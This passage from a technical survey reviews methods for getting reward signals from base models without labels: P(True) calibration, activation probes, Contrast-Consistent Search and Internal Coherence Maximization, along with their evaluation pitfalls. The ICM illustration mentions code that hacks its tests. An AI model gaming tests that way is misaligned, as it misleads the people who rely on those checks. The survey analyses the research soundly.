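When the largest model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 50%, that answer was much more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. But without worked examples from the task, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. On arithmetic, almost all of them were above 50%, including those for wrong answers.

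Whether the poor calibration matters depends on how the score is used. Correct answers still tended to get a higher P(True) than wrong ones, and adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than widening this gap. The gap is enough for sampling eight answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. Keeping every answer that scores above 50% also requires good calibration, and on arithmetic this rule would have kept nearly all the answers.

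P(True) can also be well calibrated but useless for picking out correct answers. The smaller models got almost every school maths problem wrong, so a P(True) near zero for every answer was nearly perfectly calibrated.

These experiments also used more labels than the word "zero-shot" suggests. The prompt without examples from the task still contained six hand-written examples, each with its correct verdict. The better-calibrated version used twenty examples from the test set, also with correct verdicts. The results are therefore good evidence that a pretrained model contains the information, but weaker evidence that someone could elicit it without labels.

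In one improvement that needed no labels, the researchers sampled five answers to a question and listed them all in the prompt before asking the model about one of them. This helped substantially on tasks with short answers but less on maths solutions and programs. It is easy to see which answer recurs in a list of five short ones, but five correct programs can all look different.

Models had difficulty judging their own answers, which is a harder problem for a reward signal. Judges of every size could more easily sort answers from smaller models into right and wrong. In reinforcement learning, the policy and the judge often start as copies of the same base model, so the judge has to evaluate answers like its own from the beginning. Larger judges did better, including on their own answers.

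Kadavath and colleagues also tried a model trained with human feedback. Its probabilities were far too extreme, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. The division turns a probability of 99.3% into 88%, for example. It improves calibration but doesn't help separate good answers from bad ones, because the scores stay in the same order.

The researchers point out that their tests don't distinguish the truth from what people say is true. Most of the questions had well-known answers, so the two rarely differed.

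### Choosing mathematical web pages

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Data Selection with Language Models for Mathematical Texts*, had Qwen-72B, a base model, score 11.26 million web pages, papers and code files to find good mathematical text for further pretraining.

Their prompt introduced the model as ChatGPT with extensive expertise in mathematics, then included the document and two questions: whether the document showed mathematical intelligence, and whether it was suitable for the model's own education in mathematics. For each question they rescaled the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" as above, then multiplied the two results. A page about adding matrices got 0.991 and 0.954, for a score of about 0.95. A warning to a Wikipedia user about unhelpful edits got about 0.00002. An older classifier trained to recognise mathematical text had given that warning 0.61, perhaps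 because it relied on symbols and digits.

To test the selection, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on about 2.5 billion tokens of either selected or randomly chosen pages. These are the percentages of problems each model then solved on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Base model | No further training | Random pages | Selected pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 10.96 | 10.16 | 11.02 |
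| LLaMA2-7B | 2.94 | 5.14 | 7.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.88 | 14.26 | 16.14 |

Selection helped each time, but Gemma scored barely higher than it did with no further training. Over a broader set of tests, the Mistral model trained on selected pages averaged 55.2%, and the one trained on random pages averaged 54.9%.

The scoring cost about $10,000, and the researchers estimate that expert labels would have cost over $10 million. This is a reasonable use of a base model's verdicts, but an easy one. The model had to separate mathematics from forum chatter on web pages that hadn't been optimized to fool it, whereas a reward model usually has to compare two plausible answers to the same question.

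### Small changes to the prompt

Askell and colleagues noticed in 2021 that trivial formatting could matter more than a carefully written prompt. The official version of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, is all in lower case and has spaces before the punctuation. Cleaning this up changed accuracy far more than adding the prompt's fourteen conversations, which didn't make the models less sensitive to format.

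When Wen and colleagues asked Llama 3 base models for verdicts without giving them examples, accuracy was often no better than guessing. The models judged answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), and pairs of chat responses (Alpaca). The maths test used the model with 8 billion parameters, and the other two used the one with 70 billion.

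Part of the reason was probably that the prompts in Wen and colleagues' code ended with a space, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Llama models normally attach a space to the front of the next word, so " True" is a single token. When a prompt already ends with a space, an ordinary word rarely comes next in the training text, but a number might. The model continued "The capital of France is" with Paris, but when a space was added at the end, it continued with a distance from Spain in kilometres.

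When a prompt ends with a space, the model gives both "True" and "False" a low probability of coming next. Their relative probabilities can still favour the right answer, but the model has had little training on that comparison. Shrivastava and colleagues found that removing the space gave a small improvement without examples and a larger one with randomly labelled examples.

A near-chance result may be due to a poor prompt, so a fair comparison between a new elicitation method and plain prompting requires serious effort on the plain prompt.

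### Examples with random labels

Adding a few examples usually helps, and surprisingly their labels don't have to be correct. Shrivastava and colleagues took examples from each dataset, marked half of them "True" and half "False" at random, and put them in the prompt. They measured the result as a share of the gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones:

share recovered = (accuracy with random labels − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples)

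With just two randomly labelled examples, the share was between 53% and 93% on the three datasets above.

On the chat pairs, one example with a random label gave accuracy within a percentage point of that with correct labels. On TruthfulQA, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 13 points. On the maths solutions, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61%, the best result with random labels. With correct labels, accuracy on the maths solutions kept rising up to sixteen examples, where it reached about 68%, a gain of roughly 17 points.

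Although examples with random labels can't teach the model which answers are true, they show it that a question and a claim are followed by a one-word verdict, sometimes "True" and sometimes "False". When predicting that verdict, the model can use what it learned in pretraining about how verdicts relate to claims. The even split between labels may also discourage it from calling everything true.

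This explanation fits the difference between the datasets. If the chat pairs were hard mainly because the task was unclear, any example would remove most of the difficulty. On maths, correct labels seem to help further, perhaps by showing how strictly to judge a solution with a small error.

Random labels can also reduce accuracy. In a fourth task, the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written, and examples with random labels made it significantly less accurate than no examples. Accuracy was already about 75% without examples and only about 78% with many correctly labeled ones, so there was little confusion for examples to clear up. The 53% to 93% range doesn't include this task. A model that is good at predicting text may also learn from the examples that the labels are unrelated to the posts, and then produce unrelated labels itself.

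Wen and colleagues use the helpful effect by starting their label search from about eight random labels. The model performed near chance when the search started with no labels, and the search often got stuck when every example started with a random label. Shrivastava and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by reusing the model's own predictions as examples and forcing those predictions to be consistent.

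Random labels pass the strict test for label-free elicitation because they contain no information about their examples. But the blog task shows that without correct labels, it would be hard to know whether the examples were helping.

### Predicting another model's scores

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, tested a more detailed judgement than a True/False verdict. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer a request and then rate its own answer from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then measured how closely its ratings matched those that GPT-5.4, a post-trained model from OpenAI, gave the same answer.

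They call the measure calibration, but it isn't the calibration that Kadavath and colleagues studied. It takes the average absolute difference between the two sets of five ratings, the mean absolute error or MAE, and computes

calibration = (1 − MAE / 9)²

Calibration is 1 when the base model's ratings match GPT-5.4's exactly. In one of the printed examples, the question is what type of rifle an AK-47 is. The base model wrongly called it a bullpup, a design with the magazine behind the trigger, and rated its answer 8 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 rated the answer 2 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness, 8 for coherence, and 4 for complexity and verbosity. The differences are 6, 7, 0, 2 and 2, which average 3.4. The calibration is therefore (1 − 3.4/9)², or 0.39 out of 1, even though the base model rated a wrong answer 8 for correctness.

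Here are the average scores for two base models, before and after the training that Zhang and colleagues gave them:

| Test | Qwen3-4B-Base | After training | Llama-3-8B-Base | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| WildBench v2 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

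Zhang and colleagues describe the untrained Qwen model's scores of 0.50 to 0.70 as well above random guessing, but they don't report what guessing would score on this measure. Picking every rating at random from 0 to 9 would score between about 0.27, if all the judge's ratings are 0 or 9, and 0.53, if they are all 4 or 5. The Qwen model's scores on Arena-Hard and WildBench fall within this range.

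A constant answer is a tougher comparison. A model that gave every response the same five ratings, and was off by 2 points on average, would score (1 − 2/9)², or 0.60. An error of 2 points is realistic. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the dataset behind the first row of the table, people rated correctness from 0 to 4, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Doubling these ratings, as the judge's instructions require, gives a standard deviation of about 2.5, so always answering with the mean would typically miss by around 2 points. A constant should do better on coherence, because most responses in the dataset are coherent.

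This estimate is rough because it uses human ratings of other models' responses, but it suggests that a constant rating could come close to the Qwen model's 0.63 on that test. The base model's self-ratings were also least accurate when GPT-5.4's rating was very high or very low, as one would expect if they hardly varied. In the second printed example, about a program that crashes, the base model gave itself 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, the same scores as in the rifle example. Two examples chosen for other reasons aren't conclusive, but the model seems to tend towards these scores regardless of what it is rating.

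As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues report that on HelpSteer2, GPT-5.4's rating was among the Qwen model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, against 50% for five digits picked at random. But a fixed list of common ratings would also beat 50%. A more informative test would be to shuffle the self-ratings among the responses and see how far the match rate falls. If it barely falls, the self-ratings mostly reflect which ratings are common and depend little on the response being rated.

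It is also unclear how much the prompt helped. It included examples of the required output, each of which would have needed five ratings, but the paper doesn't print the examples or explain where the ratings came from. If GPT-5.4 supplied the ratings, the "untrained" result already used external labels, and even a few labels would reveal the judge's usual range.

In each of 15 training rounds, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for good answers and accurate self-ratings, both measured against GPT-5.4's ratings. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to reproduce GPT-5.4's ratings of its responses. They report using only 160 unique examples, but these are prompts. With eight responses to each prompt in every round, GPT-5.4 could have rated up to 19,200 responses.

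Even so, 160 prompts is a small number, and the improvement held up when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated the Qwen model's responses instead, so the model is less likely to have learned only GPT-5.4's quirks. Together, these facts give some support to the view that much of the ability was already present, but they don't show that anyone could have elicited it without the ratings. And since all three judges are post-trained language models, agreement with them may not mean agreement with people.

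## Reading judgements from internal activations

A base model that gives a poor verdict may still contain the information needed for a good one. To check, researchers can ignore the model's output and read its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. The list for the last token of a response can reflect everything before it, so it is a natural place to look for a judgement of the whole response.

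A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a response's activations lie along it. A reward model's final layer does the same calculation, but ordinary reward-model training also changes the layers underneath. A probe therefore gives some idea of how much of a reward model the language model already contains.

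Researchers can set the weights using labelled examples, which tests whether the information is present. They can also set them using some other property of the activations, which might elicit a judgement without labels.

### Probes trained on preference labels

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained probes on 500 labelled pairs from each of three datasets. People chose the better response in HH-RLHF, while GPT-4 supplied the judgements in UltraFeedback and Nectar. Each cell below gives the pairwise accuracy for a pretrained model, then for its preference-trained version:

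| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 / 57.7 | 62.6 / 62.8 | 77.7 / 79.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 / 61.0 | 60.2 / 62.3 | 79.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7 / 59.4 | 62.1 / 60.0 | 75.3 / 76.3 |

Preference training changed probe accuracy by about two points at most, in either direction, so nearly everything the probes could read was already there after pretraining. Accuracy depended far more on the dataset than on the model. The low scores on HH-RLHF are partly due to noisy labels, since raters reportedly agree only about 63% of the time. The high scores on Nectar are unlikely to come from memorised labels, because a probe on Llama 2, released four months before that dataset, reached 78.3%.

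Response length could explain some of the probes' accuracy. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, their mistakes fell mostly on pairs of similar length. Galatolo and Beloucif take these to be the most subjective pairs, but a probe that relied on length would fail on the same ones. On Nectar, the mistakes tended to fall on pairs of different lengths, as they would if the probe favoured one length and the response labelled better had the other. The researchers suggest training on pairs matched for length but leave that for later work.

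The probes could also detect a preference that a small model's answers did not show. When asked directly which Nectar response was better, the instruction-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B was right 49.8% of the time, and automatic prompt optimisation changed this by at most 0.2 points. The probe on the pretrained version was right 75.3% of the time. This gap may be specific to small models, since Qwen 3 14B scored 89.9% on Nectar when asked directly.

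Post-training may even hide some preferences. PRISM is a dataset of choices by people from many backgrounds. In the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, the chosen and rejected responses had clearly different average activations, but in the post-trained version the difference was much smaller. That would fit the idea that a base model contains many people's standards and post-training favours some of them. This evidence is weaker than the accuracies in the table because it is mostly a plot of the averages.

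The probes were 5 to 15 points worse at labelling a single response as chosen or rejected than at picking between two, which matters if they are used as a reward. Their scores probably shift from one prompt to another, and this shift cancels out when both responses answer the same prompt. The labels were still useful in bulk. Galatolo and Beloucif used a probe trained on 500 labels to label up to 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs, then trained models on those pairs with DPO, a common method for learning from preference pairs. The results were about as good as training directly on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of the original labels.

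### How a weak signal can look strong

Small evaluation mistakes can make a weak preference signal look very strong. The first version of a paper by Jan Kirin, from April 2026, reported that a linear probe could pick the human-preferred HH-RLHF reply 84.5% of the time, and a small neural network 95.2%. The third version, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), reports 61.5% for the probe, on 8,000 held-out pairs, and 64.7% for the network.

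The network had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the original test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran the test, the network scored 94.9% with the replies in that order and 19.2% with the order swapped. The same bias towards one position affects verdicts from prompts, and averaging the two orders fixes it in both cases.

The linear probe's training data leaked into its test data. Each pair of replies supplied two rows, the chosen reply's activations minus the rejected reply's and the negative of that difference. Kirin had split the rows at random, so the test set contained negatives of training rows, and a probe that had fitted one row automatically got its negative right.

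Kirin also withdrew the evidence that the model represents preference as a comparison between two replies and not as a property of each. That evidence was a probe that scored one reply at a time and was right only 21.75% of the time. But for 74% of the test replies, the other reply to the same conversation was in the training set with the opposite label. The probe had learned to associate each conversation with its training label, which was wrong for the other reply. When both replies were kept on the same side of the train-test split, the probe's accuracy was 54.9%.

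A linear probe couldn't have settled the question anyway, because

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

so a probe trained on differences still gives each reply its own score. Kirin therefore compared two nonlinear networks. One that scored each reply separately got 64.9%, and one that read both together got 65.6%, a difference too small to be sure of. This is mildly good news for anyone who wants a reward, since reinforcement learning usually needs a score for each response.

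The corrected signal is weak but does better than the most obvious shortcuts. On the same 8,000 pairs, choosing the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time. Choosing the reply with larger overall activations was right 52.9% of the time, and a formula combining length and activation size did no better.

The main model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs its 48 layers four times for each token, is not a base model. Kirin probed the base model only under the second version's protocol, where it scored 55.5% against the Thinking model's 56.5%. That protocol cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. It left 649 of the 8,000 pairs identical and counted them all as errors. Giving identical pairs half credit raises the Thinking model's score to 60.6% and would raise the base model's to about 59.6%, close to the other pretrained models' scores on HH-RLHF.

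### Finding a direction without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used unlabelled data to look for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method starts with contrast pairs. Each pair contains two versions of a question such as "Are cats mammals?", one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". The model processes both versions, and researchers record its activations at the last token of each.

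The most obvious difference between the versions is the word at the end. CCS removes the average effect of this word through normalisation, which subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". Suppose an activation is a single number, and that the "Yes" versions average 4.0 and the "No" versions 1.0. If the question about cats has activations of 4.7 for "Yes" and −0.1 for "No", they become 0.7 and −1.1.

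A linear probe and a sigmoid then turn each number into a probability that the version is true. With a weight of 2 and b = 0, "Yes" gets p⁺ = sigmoid(1.4) = 0.80 and "No" gets p⁻ = sigmoid(−2.2) = 0.10. The loss for this pair is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Here it is (0.80 − 0.90)² = 0.01. Giving 0.5 and 0.5 for every question would also make this term zero, so the second part, the confidence term, adds the square of the smaller probability. Here it is 0.10² = 0.01. The total loss is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss over all the pairs. To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 for "Yes".

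Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, story endings and reading comprehension. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Several of these models had extra training on labelled tasks. For GPT-J, a base model without that training, the figures were 61.7%, 56.0% and 78.1%. CCS was more accurate than asking directly, but it recovered only part of the information in the activations.

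The consistency requirement may not contribute much to this. Burns and colleagues also tried using only the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations varied most (the top principal component), which scored 70.1% without a consistency term. Most of the performance seems to come from constructing the pairs and normalising them.

In a further test, the prompt began with a list of absurdly wrong answers. The accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, one of the fine-tuned models, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80%. A list of correct answers had a similar effect on the model's output, so the list may just have been a distraction, rather than a set of errors that the model imitated despite encoding the right answers.

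The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has the same loss as one that gives 0.1 and 0.9. Burns and colleagues scored their probes both ways on each test set and reported the better result, and later papers have done the same. Reported accuracy therefore cannot fall below 50%, and random guesses on 400 questions would average about 52%. If the probe supplies the reward, picking the wrong end would train the policy to give worse answers.

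The paper proposes a way to tell which end of the probe's scale means "true" without using labels. If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" makes a false statement, so the end where the probe puts the combined statement must be the false one. The paper presents this as possible in principle, and it depends on the model handling combined statements well.

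CCS has done worse on tasks closer to a reward signal. Wen and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 base models as a comparison for their own label search:

| Task | CCS | Label search |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, checking maths solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA, spotting misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca, comparing chat responses | 53.0 | 68.0 |

Each CCS figure is the best accuracy across all layers and both directions, so choosing it required labels. With 933 test pairs for Alpaca, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the best of many tries could easily reach 53% by chance. There is therefore little sign that CCS found anything on Alpaca, the task that most resembles judging an assistant's answers.

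### Other features fit the same loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimise the CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question instead of truth. One such property is whether the question has an even number of letters. If h is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. In the letter-counting example, the probe has a perfect loss but only reports whether the number of letters is even.

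A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Such a probe can be reversed on any chosen questions by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This doesn't change the consistency term, or the confidence term once a small correction makes it treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Choosing which questions to reverse can therefore produce any set of answers with the same corrected loss.

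The theorems prove that these probes exist, but training might never find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express them. A linear probe could detect an even number of letters, for example, only if that property corresponded to a direction in the model's activations, which seems unlikely. The feature a probe finds in practice depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model.

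The first experiment used film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the two endings. It added "Banana" after the ending in a random half of the reviews and "Shed" in the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to 50%, and many of them instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two simpler methods, the top principal component and a standard clustering algorithm, failed in the same way.

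It is a bit surprising that the consistency term didn't prevent this, because a feature that depended only on the word "Banana" would have the same value in both versions of a pair and so violate the term. The probes must have used a feature that depends on the combination of the added word and the ending. If a model represents even combinations as pointless as that one, the consistency term can't rule out much.

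Real data won't usually end in random words, but it does contain people's opinions. In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and then gave her opinion, which was positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, and the review had little effect on their predictions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may instead have detected only whether the word Alice used matched the word at the end. The opinion had less effect with an instruction-tuned version of T5, but repeating it several times produced the same result.

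The prompt could mislead some CCS probes without stating Alice's opinion of the particular example. In a task about the topics of short texts, it showed Alice answering correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. The two simpler methods still mostly gave the right topic.

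These prompts were designed to cause errors, but ordinary choices of wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, probes on Chinchilla did better when the prompt included an instruction to take questions literally and avoid common myths. The instruction adds no knowledge, so it should not affect a method meant to read what the model knows. Without labels to test prompts on, users also have no principled way to choose one.

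In some cases the label-free methods failed even though the activations contained the needed information. On the topic task with T5-11B, they performed at chance, while a probe trained on labels could solve the task.

Adding more consistency rules might exclude features like "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues doubt it would exclude opinions, because a person's beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, and representing many people's beliefs helps a model predict text. The same problem affects judgements of quality. A careless grader, a strict one and a fan of long answers can each rank responses consistently. Normalisation doesn't solve the problem either. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that normalisation removes the most prominent difference within a pair, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. Canavan and colleagues built their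 2026 stress tests around this weakness.

### Damaged examples in place of labels

Another way to find a direction is to make bad examples on purpose. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* took written descriptions of images, damaged each one, and trained a linear probe to score the original higher. For instance, "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other changes included shuffling the sentences, replacing the end of the caption with the end of another, and using a different image's caption.

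The probe read a frozen, instruction-tuned vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, so we can't tell from the results how much information about response quality a base model's activations contain. The pairs were unlabelled, but the researchers used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer to read. At one model size, reading that layer instead of the last one raised the score by 5.8 points. On VL-RewardBench, which tests judgements of responses about images, the probe on the largest model scored 72.4%, against 65.8% for GPT-4o.

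The choice of damage does much the same job as a set of labels, and the mathematics makes this fairly explicit. For each pair, let d be the activations of the original minus those of the damaged version. With a simple penalty on large weights, the best weights satisfy

w = (β / λ) × average of [sigmoid(−β w · d) × d]

where β scales the scores and λ is the strength of the penalty. The sigmoid is largest for pairs the probe still gets wrong, so those count most. Everything in w comes from the differences d. If all the damage consists of wrong colours, the probe has no reason to learn about bad reasoning, and if the damage also makes captions shorter, the probe can learn to use length. The researchers' actual training method doesn't solve this exact equation, but their experiments show the same dependence on the damage.

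One test used human-written captions as the good examples and a model's captions of the same images as the bad ones. The two sets differed in style and length as well as accuracy, and the resulting probe scored 36% on another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. Creating the bad example by changing a single word in the good one avoids most of these unintended differences, but about a third of the standard training pairs still differed in length. On the benchmark's safety and bias questions, where the correct answer can be identified by length, the probe on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the one on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. The first probe's scores tended to fall as length increased, while the second's tended to rise.

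The researchers also trained two probes on different subsets of the damaged captions. The first was trained on changes that CLIP, an older model for matching images to text, mostly missed, and the second on changes that CLIP could easily detect. The probes scored almost the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3%) but differed more on VL-RewardBench, where the first scored 72.0% at spotting hallucinations and 63.4% on reasoning, while the second scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

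Benchmark rank also did not predict how useful a probe was for best-of-16 selection, in which a model writes 16 responses and a scorer picks one. The 8-billion-parameter probe beat the 2-billion-parameter one on VL-RewardBench, 68.2% to 66.9%. But on a set of hard questions where the model's most common answer was often wrong, the smaller probe improved on majority voting by 10.8 points and the larger by 7.2. Choosing the response with the highest likelihood, which requires no training, gained 9.2 points. On two standard question sets, MathVista and MMMU, majority voting did better than the probe, and on captions the probes trained on damage were no better than the model's default output.

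Replacing the artificial damage with the model's own mistakes did help with captions. The resulting reward, mentioned earlier, reduced hallucination despite its lower benchmark accuracy. This method also needed external labels, because automatic checks had to sort the model's right outputs from its wrong ones, and about 70% of the training pairs came from questions with answer keys.

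## Labels chosen because they cohere

Because features other than truth can satisfy the consistency rule in CCS, Wen and colleagues added a more demanding requirement. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of examples together and searches for labels that the base model can predict from one another. If the labels on 200 maths solutions all follow one idea, such as "the working is correct", a model that has read 199 of them can probably guess the last, but reading them would not help if the labels were random.

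ICM uses the model's next-word probabilities, not its activations. It produces True/False labels, which researchers can put in a prompt as examples or use for fine-tuning.

### How ICM scores a set of labels

The first part of the score is mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σ log P(y_i | x_i, every other example in D with its label)

Here D is the labelled set, x_i is an example and y_i is its label. To compute one term, the algorithm puts all the other examples and their labels in the prompt, adds x_i at the end, and takes the probability the model gives y_i as the next word.

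Labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same, so the second part of the score counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σ Σ c(i, j), summed over all i and j

The function c is 1 if the labels on examples i and j contradict each other and 0 if they don't. (The paper says c checks whether two labels are consistent, which could mean the opposite, but the score subtracts I, so I must count contradictions.) The rules, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues state them in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Anthropic's summary of the work, are that two different answers to the same question can't both be correct, and that "A beats B" and "B beats A" can't both be true.

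The full score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

The weight α started at 50. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels. They based this choice on the search's speed, without checking accuracy.

They illustrate the score with two comparisons, one between honesty and lying, and one between correct code and code that hacks its tests. Taking each in both directions gives four claims:

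1. Lying is better than honesty.
2. Honesty is better than lying.
3. Code that hacks its tests is better than correct code.
4. Correct code is better than code that hacks its tests.

The method should choose the labelling False, True, False, True. The table uses invented probabilities to compare it with three other labellings. The second column shows the probability the model assigns to each label, given the other three labels in the same labelling.

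| Labels on claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label (invented) | α × P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third labelling marks both honesty and hacked tests as good. The two labels don't contradict each other, but the labelling scores badly because few writers approve of both, so neither label helps the model predict the other.

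The last row has the highest score even though it contains two contradictions. Each contradictory pair counts twice because the sum includes it in both orders, so with α at 50 it lowers the score by 2 points, as much as one label's probability falling from 90% to about 86%. The penalty is therefore weak compared with the reward for predictability. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

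### The search

Even 256 examples have 2^256 possible labellings, so ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Choose eight examples, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example. It can be one that already has a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled examples that share a consistency rule with labelled ones are up to 100 times as likely to come up.
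3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable with all the other labelled examples in the prompt.
4. Repair contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of the two labels and take the one with the highest U, if that improves on the current score.
5. Compare the new U with the old one. If it has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d / T), and otherwise undo it.

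Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. T is a temperature, an idea from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some changes for the worse early on so that it doesn't get stuck. At step n,

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n))

which starts at 10 and falls to about 1.5 by step 256.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters. Suppose the existing labels are consistently wrong about a question and the new label is right. If the algorithm scored the new label before repairing contradictions, the contradiction would count against it. Repairing first lets the algorithm change the old labels instead.

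The acceptance rule also favors easy examples. Every added label contributes a log-probability below zero, so it lowers U unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. A label with a probability of 90% that doesn't help predict the others lowers U by 50 × 0.105, or 5.3 points. The search accepts such a label 59% of the time at the start but only 3% at step 256. Under the same condition, a label with a probability of 99% lowers U by half a point, and the search still accepts it 72% of the time at step 256.

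These figures use the formula as printed. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) ran the algorithm with α at 50 and reported coherence scores of roughly 100 to 150. The printed U can never be above zero, so their code, at least, must compute something different.

### What stops the reversed labelling from winning

The second row of the table reverses every label in the first, and it contains no contradictions either. On comparisons, a fully reversed labelling always passes the consistency check, because two opposite labels are still opposite after both are reversed. The rule for maths catches some reversals. If a problem has one right answer and three different wrong ones, reversing the labels marks the three wrong answers True, and they contradict each other.

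On comparisons, the method therefore works only if the model finds the ordinary labelling easier to predict than the reversed one. There is some reason to expect this, since "True" follows true claims more often than false ones in most writing. But a long prompt full of reversed labels can teach the model the reversed pattern, making each reversed label easy to predict from the others.

Mutual predictability can score reversed labels as highly as ordinary ones, even when the model starts with a strong preference for the ordinary meaning. Suppose a model initially assigns 95% probability to labels having their ordinary meaning and 5% to their being reversed, and under either reading it predicts each label with 90% probability. After seeing 19 reversed labels, it becomes practically certain of the reversed reading, so it gives a twentieth reversed label a probability of 90%. After 19 ordinary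 labels, it gives a twentieth ordinary label the same probability, so the two labellings tie.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyse a close relative of ICM's score that doesn't have this problem. Their coherence predicts each label only from the labels before it:

χ = Σ log₂ P(y_n | x_n, examples 1 to n − 1 with their labels)

For an ideal predictor, this total is the logarithm of the probability of the whole labelling. When the labels are reversed, the predictor gives the first few a low probability, which lowers the total. In the toy example, the reversed labelling is about 19 times less probable than the ordinary one, whether there are 20 examples or 2,000.

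ICM may avoid the reversed labelling mainly because its search starts from eight random labels. These are about as likely to support one reading as the other, so the model uses the ordinary reading to label the next example, and each later label strengthens that reading. Wen and colleagues tested the worst case by making all the starting labels wrong, and accuracy on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B fell only moderately. In the toy example, eight wrong labels would easily have overturned the 95% preference, so the real model's preference for the ordinary meaning of "True" must be much stronger.

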